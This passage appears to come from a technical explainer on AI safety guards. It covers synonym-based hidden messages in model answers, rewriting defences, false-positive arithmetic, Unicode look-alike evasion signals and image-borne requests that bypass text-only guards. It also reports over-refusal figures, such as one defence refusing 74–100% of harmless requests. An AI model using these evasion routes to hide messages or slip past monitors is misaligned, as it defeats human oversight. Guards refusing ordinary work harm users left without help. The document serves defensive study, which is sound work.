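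Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, measured how much rewriting degrades harmless text. They studied secret messages encoded in a model's answers through the choice between synonyms, such as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. They compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only those flagged by a detector, which they ran at a sensitive setting and a strict one.

| Policy | Secret messages disrupted | Harmless answers rewritten |
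|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Sensitive detector | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Strict detector | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting worked almost perfectly, but the strict detector flagged synonym messages no more often than harmless answers. The sensitive setting protected more but changed a third of the harmless answers. These messages were only one to four bits long, so the results may not apply to longer ones.

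Averages can understate the effect on people whose text changes. In a later test, the defence rewrote 16 of 48 harmless answers. The average similarity to the originals across all 48 was 0.987, where 1 means identical, but that included the 32 unchanged answers. Among the rewritten ones, the average was 0.960 and the lowest score was 0.92. The 48 answers also became 7% longer on average, which implies an increase of about 22% for those that changed.

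A similarity score is not proof that a rewrite preserved every fact. One changed digit in a dosage or symbol in a program could matter more than a reworded paragraph. The team also used the same model to rewrite the answers and score their similarity. Rewriting everything makes sense where exact wording is unimportant and hidden messages are a serious concern, but it is a poor default for a chatbot that writes code.

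### A million prompts

To see what a guard's errors mean at scale, suppose that an operator receives a million prompts and one in a thousand is harmful. With the rates for the smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model, a 9.5% miss rate and a 4.3% false-positive rate, the guard catches

1,000 × (1 − 0.095) = 905

harmful prompts and misses 95. It also flags

999,000 × 0.043 = 42,957

harmless ones. Only 905 of its 43,862 flags, or 2.1%, are correct. If the guard blocked every prompt it flagged, it would turn away about 47 harmless prompts for each harmful one it stopped.

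Lowering the miss rate hardly helps with this. Even if a guard caught all 1,000 harmful prompts, only 2.3% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Dimgba and Williams cite Axelsson, who pointed out the same problem with intrusion alarms in 2000.

The effect of adding a second check depends on how the operator combines it with the first. Suppose the second check has a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first's.

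| Design | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guard alone | 905 | 42,957 | 2.1% |
| Flag if either check objects | 995 | 52,517 | 1.9% |
| Flag only if both object | 860 | 430 | 67% |

The second design catches 90 more harmful prompts but flags 9,560 more harmless ones, about 106 for each extra harmful prompt it catches. The third misses 45 more harmful prompts than the first guard alone but avoids nearly all its false alarms. It also saves computing power, since the second check runs only on the 43,862 prompts that the first one flagged.

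The assumption that the two checks make errors independently is optimistic. A harmless question about poisons may trigger both checks for the same reason, so the third design would probably flag more than 430 in practice. The design also works only if the first check covers every disguise, because the second never runs on a message that the first one passes. A decoder or a look-alike table therefore needs to be able to escalate a message on its own, while the classifier decides whether to block it.

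The figure of 42,957 may be too high for ordinary traffic, because benchmarks often include deliberately difficult harmless prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked about 78 of 100 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous but only about 13 of 100 ordinary ones. Anthropic's final system, which covers a much narrower set of harms, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, it would refuse about 500 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. An operator would need to measure the rate on its own traffic.

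### Should odd-looking text count against its sender?

Step 3 of the pipeline gives the guard a record of what cleaning changed. Few people put a Cyrillic "а" inside "pineapple" by accident, so it seems reasonable to use this record as evidence of evasion. The strength of that evidence depends on how common such text is in harmless messages.

Suppose that some kind of odd text appears in 5% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones, making it 50 times as common in harmful prompts. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, the text appears in 50 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, so about 95% of the prompts that contain it are harmless. That justifies checking these prompts more closely, but not blocking them.

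The operator can improve these odds by counting only changes that have no ordinary explanation. A joiner is correct spelling between certain Sinhala letters but not inside an English word. The Unicode Consortium suggests other signs to look for in names, such as more than four accents in a row, or digits from two number systems in one string. Mixed digits can mislead a reader because the Bengali digit four, "৪", looks like an 8. In running text, though, these signs can be innocent, since a language lesson might quote Bengali digits beside Western ones.

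If cleaning the text also changes the verdict, that is better evidence of evasion, for example when only the cleaned copy matches the word list. The match can still be a coincidence, as with the Russian word "сор", which looks like the English "cop".

Guards should not treat language or script as suspicious in itself. If they did, Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters would face extra checks because of how they normally write, as would programmers who paste Base64 and mathematicians who use special letters. *HaloGuard 1.0* balances its training data to avoid treating language or script as a sign of harm. How much such checks would burden ordinary users is largely unknown. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not test their defences on harmless text that looks encoded.

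### How much of the refusing does the guard do?

These drawbacks are worth accepting only if the guard prevents harm that the model would not prevent on its own. A common test is to send harmful requests to the whole system and count refusals, but that count combines the guard's blocks with the model's own refusals.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two without running any new tests. Their guard replaced each blocked answer with a fixed message, so they could count its blocks by searching for that exact message. A second model then identified refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share of the refusals is

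share = blocks / (blocks + model refusals).

They put WildGuard in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test.

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

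In the first row, the guard accepts only text, so the request never reached it. In another test, the same guard blocked all 100 requests written as plain text and none of them when they were sent as images. A guard that accepts images blocked 99 of 100 in both forms. A system that accepts images therefore needs such a guard, or must extract the text before step 2.

The last row describes a test in which the evaluator mistakenly gave the guard the original request. A real guard would see only the sender's disguised version. The team found that one defence's reference code made this mistake easy because it stored only one version of each prompt and used it at every stage.

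The guard's share doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests. To measure that, the operator has to run the same requests without the guard. In the realistic setting of the middle row, the guard reduced harmful answers from 39–60% to 25–48%. That is a drop of 9 to 20 points, although the guard blocked 28 to 30 requests in each test. So roughly one-third to two-thirds of its blocks prevented a harmful answer, and most of the others stopped requests that would have failed anyway.

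The operator should run the same comparison on harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested defences on Google's Gemini models, and the one with the fewest harmful answers also refused 74% to 100% of the harmless requests.
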